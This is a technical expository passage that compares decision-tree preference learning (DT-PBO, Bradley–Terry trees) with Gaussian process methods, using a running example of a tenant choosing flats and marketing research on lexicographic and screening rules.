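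Liu and Shih (2016), in *Score-Scale Decision Tree for Paired Comparison Data*, turn comparisons into numbers by giving each option 2 points for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. An ordinary regression tree then groups people by the points they gave to all the options. Within each leaf, the average points rank the options in the same order as the Bradley–Terry model would. Points are a fair measure only when options face similar rivals, since a mediocre option can collect many points against bad ones.

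Bradley–Terry trees keep the probability model and fit it separately in each group. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning* (Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, 2011) begins with one fit for everybody. It then measures how far each person's answers deviate from that fit, orders people by an attribute such as age, and adds up the deviations in that order. If age makes no difference, the running total fluctuates around zero. If tastes change at a certain age, the total drifts steadily away from zero and then returns. The algorithm splits on the attribute with the most significant drift, chooses the cut-off that best fits the data, and repeats this within each group. It stops when no drift is significant after correcting for the number of attributes tested, or when a group becomes too small.

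Strobl and colleagues applied this to 192 people who had judged the attractiveness of six finalists in a televised modelling contest from photographs. The first split was at age 52. Below that age, regular viewers of the series rated one finalist, Hana, far above the eventual winner, but women who had not watched it preferred the winner. In a second example, 303 business students in Vienna compared six foreign universities. Most groups favoured London, but commerce students with good French and poor Italian favoured Paris. Students with good Italian and Spanish favoured Barcelona, although that leaf contained only eight people.

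All three methods need a fixed list of options. Each leaf of the Viennese tree contains a value for each of six universities, including London and Paris, but can't provide one for a seventh. A tenant looking through new listings needs a tree that splits flats by their attributes, so that it can assign a value to a flat nobody has compared yet.

### How DT-PBO divides the options

DT-PBO builds such a tree directly from winners and losers. At each node, it considers every candidate split, meaning an attribute together with a threshold. For a given split, a comparison counts as +1 if the winner falls on one side and the loser on the other, as −1 if they fall the opposite way round, and as 0 if both fall on the same side. The consistency score of the split is

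score = |Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N| / N

where Z₁ to Z_N are these counts for the N comparisons at the node. The absolute value is there because it does not matter which side wins, as long as the same side keeps winning. The first version of the paper left out the division by N. Within a node this makes no difference to the choice of split, since N is the same for every candidate.

Suppose the tenant compares every pair among the four flats. A and B are cheap, and A and C allow pets. The coin toss between B and C favours B. Counting a win for the cheaper side or for the side that allows pets as +1 gives the following scores.

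| Comparison | Split on rent | Split on pets |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0 | +1 |
| A beats C | +1 | 0 |
| A beats D | +1 | +1 |
| B beats C | +1 | −1 |
| B beats D | +1 | 0 |
| C beats D | 0 | +1 |
| Consistency score | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The algorithm therefore splits on rent first. Any threshold between 900 and 1,200 gets the same score, so these answers cannot locate the tenant's cut-off more precisely.

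Each side becomes its own node, with only the comparisons in which both flats fall on that side. The cheap side keeps "A beats B" and the expensive side keeps "C beats D". The other four comparisons each pair a cheap flat with an expensive one, so the algorithm ignores them when looking for further splits. The two flats on each side differ on pets, so each side splits once more with a perfect score of 1, and the tree ends with one flat in each of four leaves.

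The procedure greedily chooses the best split at each node and never revises earlier ones. Users can set a minimum score, a minimum number of comparisons per node or a maximum depth. DT-PBO uses none of these by default, because setting comparisons aside already keeps the tree from growing very deep. If a split divides the flats in half and the compared pairs are random, each side receives only about a quarter of the comparisons. Starting from thirty comparisons, each node would have seven or eight after one split and about two after the next. An ordinary regression tree starting from thirty examples would still have seven or eight per node after two splits.

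### From leaves to utilities

Once the tree is complete, all the comparisons come back, including the ones set aside, and the algorithm uses them to estimate a utility for each leaf. Before seeing any answers, it gives every leaf an independent normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²_prior. With the probit likelihood, the best-fitting leaf utilities f₁ to f_m minimise

L(f) = −Σₖ ln Φ(zₖ) + Σⱼ fⱼ² / (2σ²_prior)

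where zₖ is the utility of the winner's leaf minus that of the loser's leaf, divided by √2 σ_noise. Here σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise in one option's utility, so √2 σ_noise is the σ of the earlier formulas. A comparison between two flats in the same leaf always has z = 0 and a probability of 0.5, and has no influence on the estimates.

For a fixed tree, DT-PBO is a Gaussian process whose kernel equals σ²_prior for two options in the same leaf and 0 for two options in different leaves. A radial basis function kernel makes similarity decrease with distance, whereas DT-PBO learns from the answers which flats belong together. It then treats that grouping as certain, so its uncertainty about the utilities doesn't include uncertainty about the tree.

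The Laplace approximation again gives the uncertainty. The covariance matrix of the leaf utilities is (I/σ²_prior + Λ)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and Λ is defined as before, but with leaves in place of options. The matrix has one row per leaf instead of one per option, which makes the method fast. If sixty flats fall into six leaves, it has 36 entries instead of 3,600.

Only the ratio of the two variances, λ = σ²_noise/σ²_prior, affects the result. Measuring utilities in units of σ_noise removes σ_noise from the first term of L and leaves λ as the only constant in the second. Leenders and colleagues show that the choice of the next question also depends only on this ratio. The revised DT-PBO sets λ to 1/4, so the standard deviation of the prior is twice that of the noise.

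The effect of λ is easiest to see if the example tree stops after its first split. It then has two leaves, cheap and expensive, and four comparisons between them, all of which the cheap side won. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives

λz = 4φ(z)/Φ(z)

where z is the difference between the two leaves in units of σ.

| λ | Fitted difference z | Probability of choosing a cheap flat, from z alone | The same, allowing for uncertainty in z |
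|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.67 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The tenant's true probability of choosing the cheaper flat, averaged over these four pairs, is 0.79. A larger λ means more noise relative to the prior, so four answers that happened to agree move the estimate less.

With the full tree and λ = 1/4, the fitted utilities of A, B, C and D are 1.12, 0.35, −0.35 and −1.12 in units of σ. The true utilities, in the same units and shifted to average zero, are 1, 0, 0 and −1. The fitted values are about right for the best and worst flats, but the model rates B above C because of a comparison that was decided by chance.

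These fitted utilities sum to zero because the prior pulls their average to zero and comparisons cannot determine the zero point. Because the zero point stays undetermined, each leaf also keeps σ²_prior/m of its prior variance, where m is the number of leaves, however many questions the tenant answers. DT-PBO removes this remaining variance by requiring the utilities to sum to zero, which subtracts σ²_prior/m from every entry of the covariance matrix. The subtraction cancels out in the variance of the difference between two leaves' utilities, so the constraint makes each leaf's uncertainty easier to interpret but changes no predicted choice.

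### How far to trust the first split

If the coin toss between B and C had gone the other way, the two scores in the example would have swapped and the tree would have split on pets first, so one arbitrary answer determined the first split. Any method would be unreliable with so few comparisons, but the question is how quickly this risk falls as comparisons are added.

Leenders and colleagues offer a guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For K candidate splits and N comparisons at a node, they prove that

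P(some score is off by ε or more) ≤ 2K exp(−Nε²/2)

The proof is correct, but its guarantee is weak at the sample sizes people use with this method. With ten candidate splits and 30 comparisons, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that every score is within 0.63 of its expected value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing this margin to 0.1 takes about 1,200 comparisons. The bound also assumes independent comparisons, but DT-PBO chooses each new question based on earlier answers.

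The bound also does not guarantee that the algorithm picks the right split. Whether it does depends on how far apart the best two scores are. Suppose that a low rent is worth 1.5 to the tenant and pets are still worth 1, so the tree should split on rent first. For random pairs of the four flats, the expected scores are 0.52 for rent and 0.33 for pets. After 30 random questions, pets would still have the higher observed score about 18% of the time, by a normal approximation. A wrong first split need not ruin the predictions, since later splits can use the other attribute. It is a bigger problem for the claim that trees are readable, because people are likely to assume that the top split shows what the tenant cares about most.

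For Bradley–Terry trees, Strobl and colleagues require a statistically significant result before every split, a safeguard that DT-PBO lacks. In the example with six answers, four comparisons were between options on opposite sides of the rent split, and the cheaper side won all four. If every answer were a coin toss, one side or the other would win all four one time in eight, so the split would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The drawback is that a tenant who answers only a few questions might get no tree at all.

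### What the algorithm sets aside

Each answer takes a person some effort, so setting straddling comparisons aside looks wasteful. Leenders and colleagues defend it with two arguments. The first is that a split within the cheap flats should depend on how the tenant chooses among cheap flats, and including comparisons with expensive ones would change what the score measures. This is true by definition, but it does not show that the other comparisons are uninformative.

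The second argument addresses that point. It writes the utility of a flat as

f(x) = γs(x) + h(x)

where s(x) is +1 on the better side of the split and −1 on the other side, and h(x) is the part of the utility that the split leaves unexplained. The split thus creates a gap of 2γ. If h never differs by as much as 2γ between a flat on one side and a flat on the other, then every flat on the better side has a higher utility than every flat on the worse side. The outcome of a straddling comparison follows from the split alone and cannot help to choose any later split.

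The tenant in the example fails this condition. The rent split creates a gap of 1, but the value of pets also differs by 1 between B and C, so the tenant is indifferent between them. When a utility is a sum of separate contributions, the condition requires the first attribute to outweigh all the others combined. With ten equally important attributes, the gap is 1, but the unexplained part can differ by 9. The first version of the paper acknowledges that straddling comparisons may contain relevant information about other attributes, and calls this a problem when there are more than ten of them.

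Noise weakens the argument further, because the proof concerns utilities, whereas people's answers are probabilistic. Suppose that pets are worth 2 and a low rent is worth 1, and the tree splits on pets first. The condition now holds, because the gap is 2 and the remaining difference is at most 1. Yet the tenant would choose A over D 99.9% of the time and C over B only 84% of the time. Each pair has one option on each side of the split, and the difference between the two percentages is due entirely to rent.

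In practice, the loss may be small. Leenders and colleagues tried an alternative on the breast-cancer survey, in which a straddling comparison stays with the side that contains its winner but cannot influence another split on the same attribute. This made the trees much larger. Accuracy on the training comparisons rose from 97% to 100%, while accuracy on new comparisons was 60%, compared with 63% for the standard method. The standard deviations were around 30 percentage points, so the test shows no clear difference in accuracy, but it does support the claim that setting comparisons aside keeps the trees readable.

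### Preferences the score cannot see

The consistency score fails on some preferences, however many questions the person answers. Suppose a tenant wants either a furnished flat on a short lease or an unfurnished flat on a long lease. The utility is 1 for these two combinations and 0 for the other two.

A tree can represent this preference perfectly by splitting on furniture and then on the lease. But if all four kinds of flat appear equally often, neither attribute alone separates winners from losers. When both leases are short, the furnished flat wins and counts as +1 for the furniture split, and when both are long, the unfurnished flat wins and counts as −1. The coin tosses between equally good flats cancel out on average, so the expected score is zero. A split on the lease also has an expected score of zero.

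With real answers, the observed score will rarely be exactly zero, and DT-PBO's default settings allow it to split on a chance imbalance. If it happens to split on furniture first, splitting on the lease then separates winners from losers cleanly on both sides. But if the flats have many other attributes, the largest chance imbalance will often belong to one of those. Requiring a minimum score would protect the tree against noise but also prevent the lucky split. Greedy trees that learn from ordinary numerical data have the same weakness, because they also judge each split without looking ahead to the next one.

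DT-PBO also can't record indifference, which is odd for a model that treats all the options in a leaf as equally good. If a question pairs flats at 600 and 1,000 with the same pet policy, the tenant has to pick one, and the algorithm may later split on that choice. Leenders and colleagues list handling indifference as future work.

Other models show how it could be done. Bradley–Terry trees use an extension in which each option has a positive worth, w for one and v for the other, and the probability of a tie is

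P(tie) = ν√(wv) / (w + v + ν√(wv))

The constant ν sets how common ties are, and with ν = 0 the model reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry. Ties are most likely between options of equal worth, where ν = 0.5 gives a probability of 0.2. When students in Vienna were allowed to declare a tie, 67 of the 303 could not decide between Milan and Barcelona. Liu and Shih also allow ties, and give each tied option one point.

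### Grouping users with a second tree

So far, the tree starts from scratch for every new person. A letting agency with records of earlier tenants could do better by learning which tenants have similar tastes. The consistency score cannot find such groups, because each comparison is made by one person. The winner and loser therefore have the same user attributes, so any split between users puts them on the same side and the comparison counts as 0.

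Leenders and colleagues therefore add a second tree that divides users, with a different score. For each group and each pair of options, the score takes the absolute difference between the numbers of users who preferred each option. It then adds these differences over all pairs and both groups. Suppose ten pet owners all choose C over B, while ten tenants without pets all choose B over C. In a single group, their preferences cancel out and the score is 0. After a split on pet ownership, each group scores 10, for a total of 20.

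Each leaf of the user tree holds an ordinary DT-PBO tree that divides the options for that group of users, and both levels remain readable. A new user goes to the leaf that matches their attributes and starts from the average utilities of the earlier users there. The algorithm assigns high uncertainty to these starting values so that the new user's own answers can quickly outweigh them.

The user score is flawed too, because no split can lower it. If six tenants divide three to three over a pair of flats, the score is 0. Splitting them by an irrelevant attribute may well produce one group that favours the first flat two to one and another that favours the second two to one, which raises the score to 2. Chance differences between small groups can therefore increase the score. Bradley–Terry trees, which divide people for the same purpose, use significance tests to guard against this. Leenders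 and colleagues instead capped the depth of both trees at five levels.

Leenders and colleagues tested the method on 900 people's rankings of sushi, rebuilding the user tree after every 50 people. When everyone had ranked the same ten kinds, starting from earlier users' utilities reduced regret sooner, but reaching zero regret took about as many questions as it did without them. When each person had ranked ten kinds out of 100, regret fell as the trees grew but never reached zero, because some of the 100 kinds inevitably shared a leaf. They conclude that the method needs more work before it significantly improves on starting without earlier users' utilities.

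They did not compare it with a Gaussian process, arguing that the construction does not carry over directly. However, a Gaussian process can use personal attributes in its kernel, as Benavoli and Azzimonti's did with the ages and occupations of film viewers. One could also put a separate Gaussian process in each leaf of the user tree. This would keep the groups of people readable and lose only the readable account of what each group wants.

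## Whether human preferences contain jumps

A decision tree's utility jumps at every threshold, while a Gaussian process with the usual kernels makes utility continuous, so the choice between the models depends partly on whether people's utilities change abruptly. Consumer researchers have found many people who seem to use cut-offs. But a cut-off in someone's choices does not necessarily mean that their utility jumps, and the usual experiments cannot distinguish the two.

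### Four patterns that look alike

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| True discontinuity | Utility drops by 1 as soon as the rent exceeds 1,000 |
| Steep but continuous change | Utility falls steadily by 1 as the rent rises from 950 to 1,050 |
| Categorical attribute | The landlord either allows pets or does not |
| Refusal to trade | The tenant rejects any flat that bans pets, however low the rent |

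Distinguishing a discontinuity from a steep slope requires closely spaced rents. Suppose a tenant must choose between a cheaper flat that bans pets and a more expensive one that allows them, and that pets are worth 1. If the rents are 950 and 1,050, the lower rent is also worth 1 under either pattern, so the tenant picks each flat half the time and an experiment using only these rents could not tell the patterns apart. If the rents are 999 and 1,001, a tenant with a discontinuity still picks each flat half the time, but for a tenant with a steep slope the lower rent is worth only 0.02. If the noise in the difference between the two utilities has a standard deviation of 1, the tenant with the steep slope picks the flat that allows pets with probability Φ(0.98), or 84% of the time.

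A categorical attribute has no intermediate values across which utility could jump. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, a law review article, describes a similar distinction that the legal scholar Lee Fennell draws between lumpy supply and lumpy demand. Supply is lumpy when a good, such as a dog, comes only in whole units. Demand is lumpy when utility jumps at some quantity. *DT-PBO* conflates the two when it argues that discrete data make a utility discontinuous. If "no pets" and "pets" are coded as 0 and 1, a smooth curve can pass through any pair of utilities at those two points.

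Refusing to trade one attribute for another is also a separate matter, because it concerns how attributes combine. The tenant with the cut-off at 1,000 has a jump but trades freely, since a low rent makes up for a ban on pets. Another tenant's utility might rise by 10 if pets are allowed and fall gradually, by at most 1, as rent goes from the lowest in the city to the highest. This tenant would never give up pets for a lower rent, even though their utility has no jump in rent.

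### Rules for choosing without trade-offs

Marketing researchers call a rule non-compensatory if strength on one attribute cannot make up for weakness on another. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed one of the best known, elimination by aspects, in 1972. Thaler and Sunstein illustrate it in *Nudge* with someone looking for a home. The person picks the most important attribute, such as commuting time, sets a limit of thirty minutes and discards every home that exceeds it. They repeat this with other requirements, such as a rent of at most $1,500 and permission to keep dogs, until only one home is left or there are few enough to compare more carefully.

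In Tversky's version, the person picks each aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. Suppose low rent has weight 2 and pets have weight 1. Between flat B (cheap, no pets) and flat C (expensive, pets), the tenant chooses B two times out of three. Flats A and B are both cheap, but only A allows pets, so the tenant always chooses A over B, however little weight pets have. Under the probit rule, a small difference in utility would make the probability of choosing A close to 50%. Gaussian processes and DT-PBO both use that rule, so they would mispredict how consistently this tenant chooses.

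Screening rules sort options into acceptable and unacceptable. A conjunctive rule accepts a flat only if it passes every test, so "cheap and allows pets" leaves only A. A disjunctive rule accepts a flat that passes at least one test, so "cheap or allows pets" leaves A, B and C. Joining several conjunctive rules with "or" gives a disjunction of conjunctions. The tenant who wanted either a furnished flat on a short lease or an unfurnished one on a long lease used one. A decision tree can express any of these rules, because each path from the top to a leaf is a conjunction and several leaves can share a utility.

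A lexicographic rule orders options the way a dictionary orders words. A tenant who follows this rule compares two flats on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only to break a tie.

### A preference that no utility can represent

Suppose a tenant always prefers the lower rent, however small the difference, and uses floor area only to break ties. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility can represent this preference if rent and area can take any value in a range.

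At each rent, a flat of 60 square metres is better than one of 50, so its utility is higher, and the two utilities are the ends of an interval on the number line. At even a slightly higher rent, the larger flat is worse than both of these, so the interval for that rent lies entirely below theirs. Every rent therefore has its own interval, and no two overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so every rent would have a different rational number. But there are uncountably many rents and only countably many rational numbers, so such a utility cannot exist.

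This tenant's preferences are consistent and satisfy both asymmetry and negative transitivity. Those conditions guarantee a utility when there are finitely or countably many options, but not when there are uncountably many, as here. Gaussian processes and decision trees both assign each option a single real number, so neither can represent the continuous case exactly, and Debreu's result gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

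The difficulty disappears when there are finitely many levels. We can give n yes-or-no aspects, in order of importance, the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones (for example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, which is less than 1), so no combination of lesser aspects can outweigh a more important one, and adding up the weights reproduces the lexicographic order. But Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, note that with 16 aspects the largest weight must be 32,768 times the smallest, which severely strains statistical estimation.

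The same trick works for numerical attributes. If rents are whole numbers and areas run from 20 to 200 whole square metres, the utility

u = area − 181 × rent

ranks flats by rent first, because saving one unit of rent adds 181 and the largest possible loss of area subtracts only 180. This function is a flat plane with no jumps. A tree would need a separate leaf for every combination of rent and area to reproduce the same order, which makes 181,181 leaves for rents from 500 to 1,500. Someone who refuses all trade-offs is therefore not necessarily a good subject for a tree.

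### How many people use cut-offs

Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, modelled choice in two stages: a person first screens the options, then chooses among those that pass by a standard random-utility model. They fitted the model to choices between hypothetical cameras, and a conjunctive screen fitted better than a disjunctive one. According to Yee and colleagues' summary, 58% of respondents screened on one feature, 33% on two and 2% on three, while 8% weighed all the features against each other. The study observed only final choices, not the screening, so these percentages are estimates that depend on the two-stage model being right.

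Yee and colleagues compared lexicographic and additive models. They asked 339 students about 32 smartphones that differed in seven features, such as brand, price and whether the phone had a keyboard. About half the students ranked all 32 phones. The others first picked the phones they would seriously consider and ranked only those. After a short intelligence test to clear their memory, everyone ranked two new sets of four phones, which the researchers used to test each model's predictions.

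Fitting the lexicographic model meant finding the order of 16 aspects that contradicted the fewest of a student's answers. There are about 21 trillion possible orders. Yee and colleagues proved that the number of errors an aspect adds depends on which aspects come before it but not on their order. The algorithm therefore has to consider only the 65,536 subsets of aspects, and it took under two seconds per student.

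They compared this model with an additive one, which gives each aspect a weight and sums the weights. Because an additive model can imitate a lexicographic rule, they also fitted a restricted version in which no weight could be more than four times another, so that trade-offs were always possible. They repeated the comparison on older data from 201 people who had rated computers with 13 two-level features.

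| Correct predictions on new options | Lexicographic | Additive, any weights | Additive, restricted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones, pairs | 74.5% | 74.3% | about 70% |
| Smartphones, first choices | 59.7% | 54.9% | about 49% |
| Computers, pairs | 79.0% | 82.7% | 66.4% |
| Computers, first choices | 68.6% | 69.2% | 55.2% |

The restricted model did worst throughout, so some features must matter far more than others to many people. It's much less clear that people refuse trade-offs altogether, because the unrestricted additive model matched the lexicographic one on pairs of smartphones and did significantly better on pairs of computers. Individuals also differed. On pairs of smartphones, the lexicographic model did better than the restricted one for 56% of students and worse for 43%.

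Also in 2007, Jedidi and Kohli's *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* reported that two-thirds of subjects used some kind of lexicographic rule when judging personal computers. Only one in five used the standard rule, so the larger figure depends on the looser variants the paper introduced. *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* (Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich, 2009) tested the algorithm of Yee and colleagues online against standard additive analysis. The additive model was more accurate overall. The lexicographic model did better on rankings than on ratings, and it fitted a considerable minority of participants better than the additive model did.

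Hauser, Toubia and colleagues had more success with a richer rule in *Disjunctions of Conjunctions, Cognitive Simplicity, and Consideration Sets* (2010). They asked people which satellite navigation devices they would consider buying. Disjunctions of conjunctions, kept short enough for a person to follow, predicted new answers better than ten other methods, including both additive and non-compensatory models. But people may well be stricter when deciding which devices to consider than when choosing between two they are already considering.

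The task seems to affect which model fits better. In the smartphone study, the lexicographic model beat the restricted additive one for 62% of the students who ranked every phone, but for only 50% of those who ranked just the phones they would consider. Full rankings also supplied more data (496 pairs per student against an average of 183), which may explain part of the difference. The closest evidence on pairwise comparisons is an experiment by Arndt Bröder (2000), which Yee and colleagues describe. Forty people chose between pairs of options that differed in four aspects. Bröder classified 28% as non-compensatory and could not classify the rest.

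### What accurate predictions leave open

Additive models predict about as well as models built on cut-offs, which is a good reason to use them for forecasting sales. But their accuracy is little evidence of how people choose, because an additive model with free weights can represent every lexicographic rule over a finite list of aspects. If everyone in the smartphone study had been strictly lexicographic, the additive model could still have done well.

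Comparing these models does not test for jumps either. The additive model in the smartphone study gave each price level its own weight, so it could include a drop of any size from one price to the next. It differed from the lexicographic model only in letting other features make up for that drop. The most common reason for rejecting a phone was a price of $499, which was among the three most important aspects for 49% of students. The phones came at only a few prices, so these answers cannot show whether utility fell suddenly at a particular price or declined steadily as the price rose to $499.

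Whether a preference contains a true jump or only a steep slope may not matter much to someone fitting a model to thirty answers. If a tenant's utility falls by 1 between rents of 995 and 1,005, and no flat on the market has a rent in that range, both predict the same choices. A model has to fit changes that are abrupt compared with the spacing of the options, whether or not they are mathematically discontinuous.

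### Cut-offs that save effort

People may also use a cut-off because it saves work. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) explain in a review that simple screening rules can balance the effort of searching against the value of finding a better product. Shoppers can also rely on regularities in the market. Cars with large engines tend to be fast and to use a lot of fuel, so a buyer who checks one of these features can often skip the others. *Discrete Choice in Marketing through the Lens of Rational Inattention* (2023) formalizes this idea in a model where processing information takes effort and people choose how much to take in. In this model, people ignore some products and attributes because they are using limited attention well, so the model doesn't need a special rule for ignoring them.

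On this account, a tenant who caps the rent at 1,000 on a property website may still have a smooth utility. The filter cuts 3,000 listings down to 200, and the tenant accepts that it will hide a few good flats at 1,010. If someone shows the tenant one of those flats next to a mediocre one at 990, the tenant may choose the one at 1,010.

The marketing evidence applies less directly to preference learning from pairs, because a person comparing only two options has nothing to screen out and saves little effort by ignoring an attribute. When options have a dozen attributes each, even a pair takes some effort to compare, and people may fall back on cut-offs. But a model that learns such a cut-off has learned the person's shortcut for comparing options. If it then withholds every flat above 1,000, it may hide flats the tenant would have liked to see.

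### A vegetarian and a gram of meat

The clearest argument for true discontinuities comes from economic theory. In *DT-PBO*, Leenders and colleagues note in a single sentence that utility can be discontinuous even without discrete data, citing the 2020 draft of *Consumption of Values* (Minardi, Wang and Gilboa, 2025). *Consumption of Values* argues that some values matter to people for what they mean, and that such values often create a discontinuity near zero. A vegetarian may see a large difference between a meal with no meat and one with a gram of it, but hardly any between one gram and two.

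Minardi and colleagues do not measure how common such preferences are. Their model is axiomatic, meaning they state conditions on a person's preferences and derive the form the utility must take. The model shows that a discontinuous utility can be coherent and gives a reason to expect a jump at zero. It does not support a jump at a rent of 1,000, which is not different in kind from the rents just above and below it.

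In *Rationality and Zero Risk*, the same three economists, Gilboa, Minardi and Wang, also ask whether people who claim to reject any chance of a bad outcome, however small, mean it literally. They call behaviour rational if the person is still comfortable with it after someone has analysed it and explained it to them. A vegetarian could face the same test by learning that a factory's bread may contain a millionth of a gram of animal fat. Some would refuse the bread, and others would decide that their rule was never meant to cover traces.

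Even for the strict vegetarian, a model doesn't need to learn where the jump is from comparisons. The designer knows in advance that it is at zero, and can add a yes-or-no attribute for whether a meal contains any meat, alongside the amount. The jump then becomes a difference between two categories, and the utility can vary smoothly with the amount within each one. A tenant's private cut-off is harder to handle because the model has to learn its position from the answers.

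## What smooth kernels do with jumps and categories

No finite set of answers can show that a tenant's utility jumps. If the answers contain no cycles, we can list the flats in order of preference, give them utilities that fall along the list, and draw a smooth curve through the values. A Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel can produce such a curve for any finite set of distinct options, because its matrix K is invertible and the weights β = K⁻¹u reproduce the chosen utilities u. A decision tree can also reproduce these utilities by giving every option its own leaf. *DT-PBO* calls the radial basis function and Matérn 5/2 kernels "incapable of modeling these discontinuities", which is true of the curve between the options, but the model can still fit the options themselves. The models differ in how many answers they need to predict well.

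### The price of a sharp drop

Suppose that two flats rent for 990 and 1,010 and are otherwise alike. The tenant's utility drops by 1 when the rent goes above a ceiling of 1,000, so with σ = 1 the tenant picks the cheaper flat 84% of the time. A radial basis function kernel with s² = 1 and a lengthscale of 300 gives the difference in utility a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.067, which puts the true difference 15 standard deviations from the mean.

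Enough answers will overcome any such prior. If the tenant compares this pair N times and picks the cheaper flat in a share p of the answers, the fitted difference d satisfies

d/v = N φ(d)(p − Φ(d)) / (Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d)))

where v is the prior variance of the difference. With p = 0.84, the model reaches d = 0.5, half the true drop, after about 2.02/v answers.

| Model | Prior standard deviation of the difference | Answers needed to learn half the drop | Prior correlation between flats at 800 and 900 |
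|---|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function, lengthscale 300 | 0.067 | 455 | 0.95 |
| Matérn 5/2, lengthscale 300 | 0.086 | 274 | 0.92 |
| Matérn 3/2, lengthscale 300 | 0.11 | 164 | 0.89 |
| Matérn 1/2, lengthscale 300 | 0.36 | 16 | 0.72 |
| Radial basis function, lengthscale 20 | 0.89 | 3 | 0.00 |
| Tree with a split at 1,000 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.00 |

The comparison favors the tree because it leaves out the answers the tree needs to find the split. A Gaussian process can also raise s², and doubling it halves the number of answers needed. Still, the gap between 455 and 1 is too large for either adjustment to close.

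The smooth kernel does much better on flats whose rents are further apart. It needs only about three answers to learn half of the difference between 900 and 1,200, but it spreads the drop over the whole range. If the model were given the exact difference, 1 in favour of the flat at 900, it would put only 0.07 of the drop between 990 and 1,010. It would also predict that a flat at 850 beats one at 900 by 0.11, although this tenant is indifferent between them.

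A shorter lengthscale sharpens the threshold, but each answer then gives information about a narrower range of rents, as the last column of the table shows. With a lengthscale of 20, an answer about a flat at 900 gives no information about one at 800. Correlations fall to 0.14 at a distance of 40, so covering rents from 500 to 1,500 takes about 25 flats for each pet policy, whereas a tree needs two leaves. The kernel depends only on the distance between two rents, so its lengthscale cannot be short near 1,000 and long everywhere else. The fitted lengthscale depends on the questions. If most of them pair flats with very different rents, a long lengthscale explains the answers well, and the threshold stays blurred.

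### Slopes and diagonals

Trees make the opposite mistake and approximate a smooth utility with jumps. Suppose a tenant's utility falls linearly by 4 as the rent rises from 500 to 1,500, and a tree divides this range into four equal leaves. The tree gives flats at 500 and 740 the same utility, so it predicts that the tenant will pick the cheaper one 50% of the time, when the true figure is 83%. Flats at 740 and 760 fall on opposite sides of a split, so the tree predicts 84% for the cheaper one, when the true figure is 53%. Doubling the number of leaves halves these errors in utility, but thirty comparisons rarely support more than a few leaves.

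A trade-off between two attributes is harder still for a tree, because each split tests only one attribute. Suppose a tenant accepts a flat if its rent is at most 20 per square metre, and flats are spread evenly from 25 to 75 square metres and from 500 to 1,500 in rent. The boundary between accepted and rejected flats runs diagonally across this range. A tree that cuts floor area into four equal bands and picks the best rent threshold in each has eight leaves and misjudges one flat in 16. With eight bands and 16 leaves, it misjudges one in 32. *DT-PBO* acknowledges that a thin diagonal ridge of good options forces the tree into many small regions. A designer who suspects such a trade-off can add rent per square metre as an attribute, after which one split is enough.

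Additive utilities also require many leaves. If six yes-or-no attributes each contribute the same amount, the utility takes only seven distinct values, but an exact tree needs 64 leaves, one for each combination.

### The tree as a Gaussian process

These opposite errors come from two versions of the same model, because DT-PBO is a Gaussian process once its tree is fixed. To see why, let h(x) be a vector with one entry per leaf, equal to 1 for the leaf that contains x and 0 for the others. The utility of x is then

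u(x) = h(x)ᵀf

where f lists the leaf utilities, which are independent and normal under DT-PBO's prior. The utilities of any set of options are therefore linear combinations of normal variables, and so jointly normal, as a Gaussian process requires. The kernel is

k(x, y) = h(x)ᵀ (σ²_prior I) h(y)

which gives the values stated earlier, σ²_prior within a leaf and 0 between leaves.

The rest of the Gaussian process method carries over. When several options share a leaf, K is singular, so the penalty ½uᵀK⁻¹u is undefined. Substituting u = Kβ gives ½βᵀKβ, which equals Σⱼ fⱼ²/(2σ²_prior), the penalty DT-PBO uses. For an unseen flat, the Gaussian process estimate k(x)ᵀβ is the utility of the flat's leaf.

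Take the tree that stops after its first split, and compare its kernel with a radial basis function kernel on rent alone.

| Pair of flats | Tree with a split at 1,000 | Radial basis function, lengthscale 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 and 990 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 990 and 1,010 | 0 | 0.998 |
| 1,010 and 1,200 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 900 and 1,200 | 0 | 0.61 |

Requiring the leaf utilities to sum to zero does not change the predicted choices. With m leaves, it changes the kernel to σ²_prior(1 − 1/m) within a leaf and −σ²_prior/m between leaves. With two leaves, the correlation between them is −1 because each utility is the negative of the other.

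The two methods differ in the shape of the kernel and in how much of it they learn from the answers. The Gaussian process with a smooth kernel learns a few numbers, such as lengthscales, while DT-PBO learns an entire partition. Since every partition defines a kernel, DT-PBO could in principle also compare partitions by their marginal likelihood.

### What the theory of linear estimators shows

Statisticians have studied the error that blurring causes in regression, where the data are noisy scores instead of comparisons. Suppose the rents are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and we have n evenly spaced scores. Averaging the scores over a window of width h blurs a jump across a band about h wide, which adds a squared error proportional to h. Noise adds a squared error proportional to 1/(nh). The total is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/2), and it then shrinks only as n^(−1/2).

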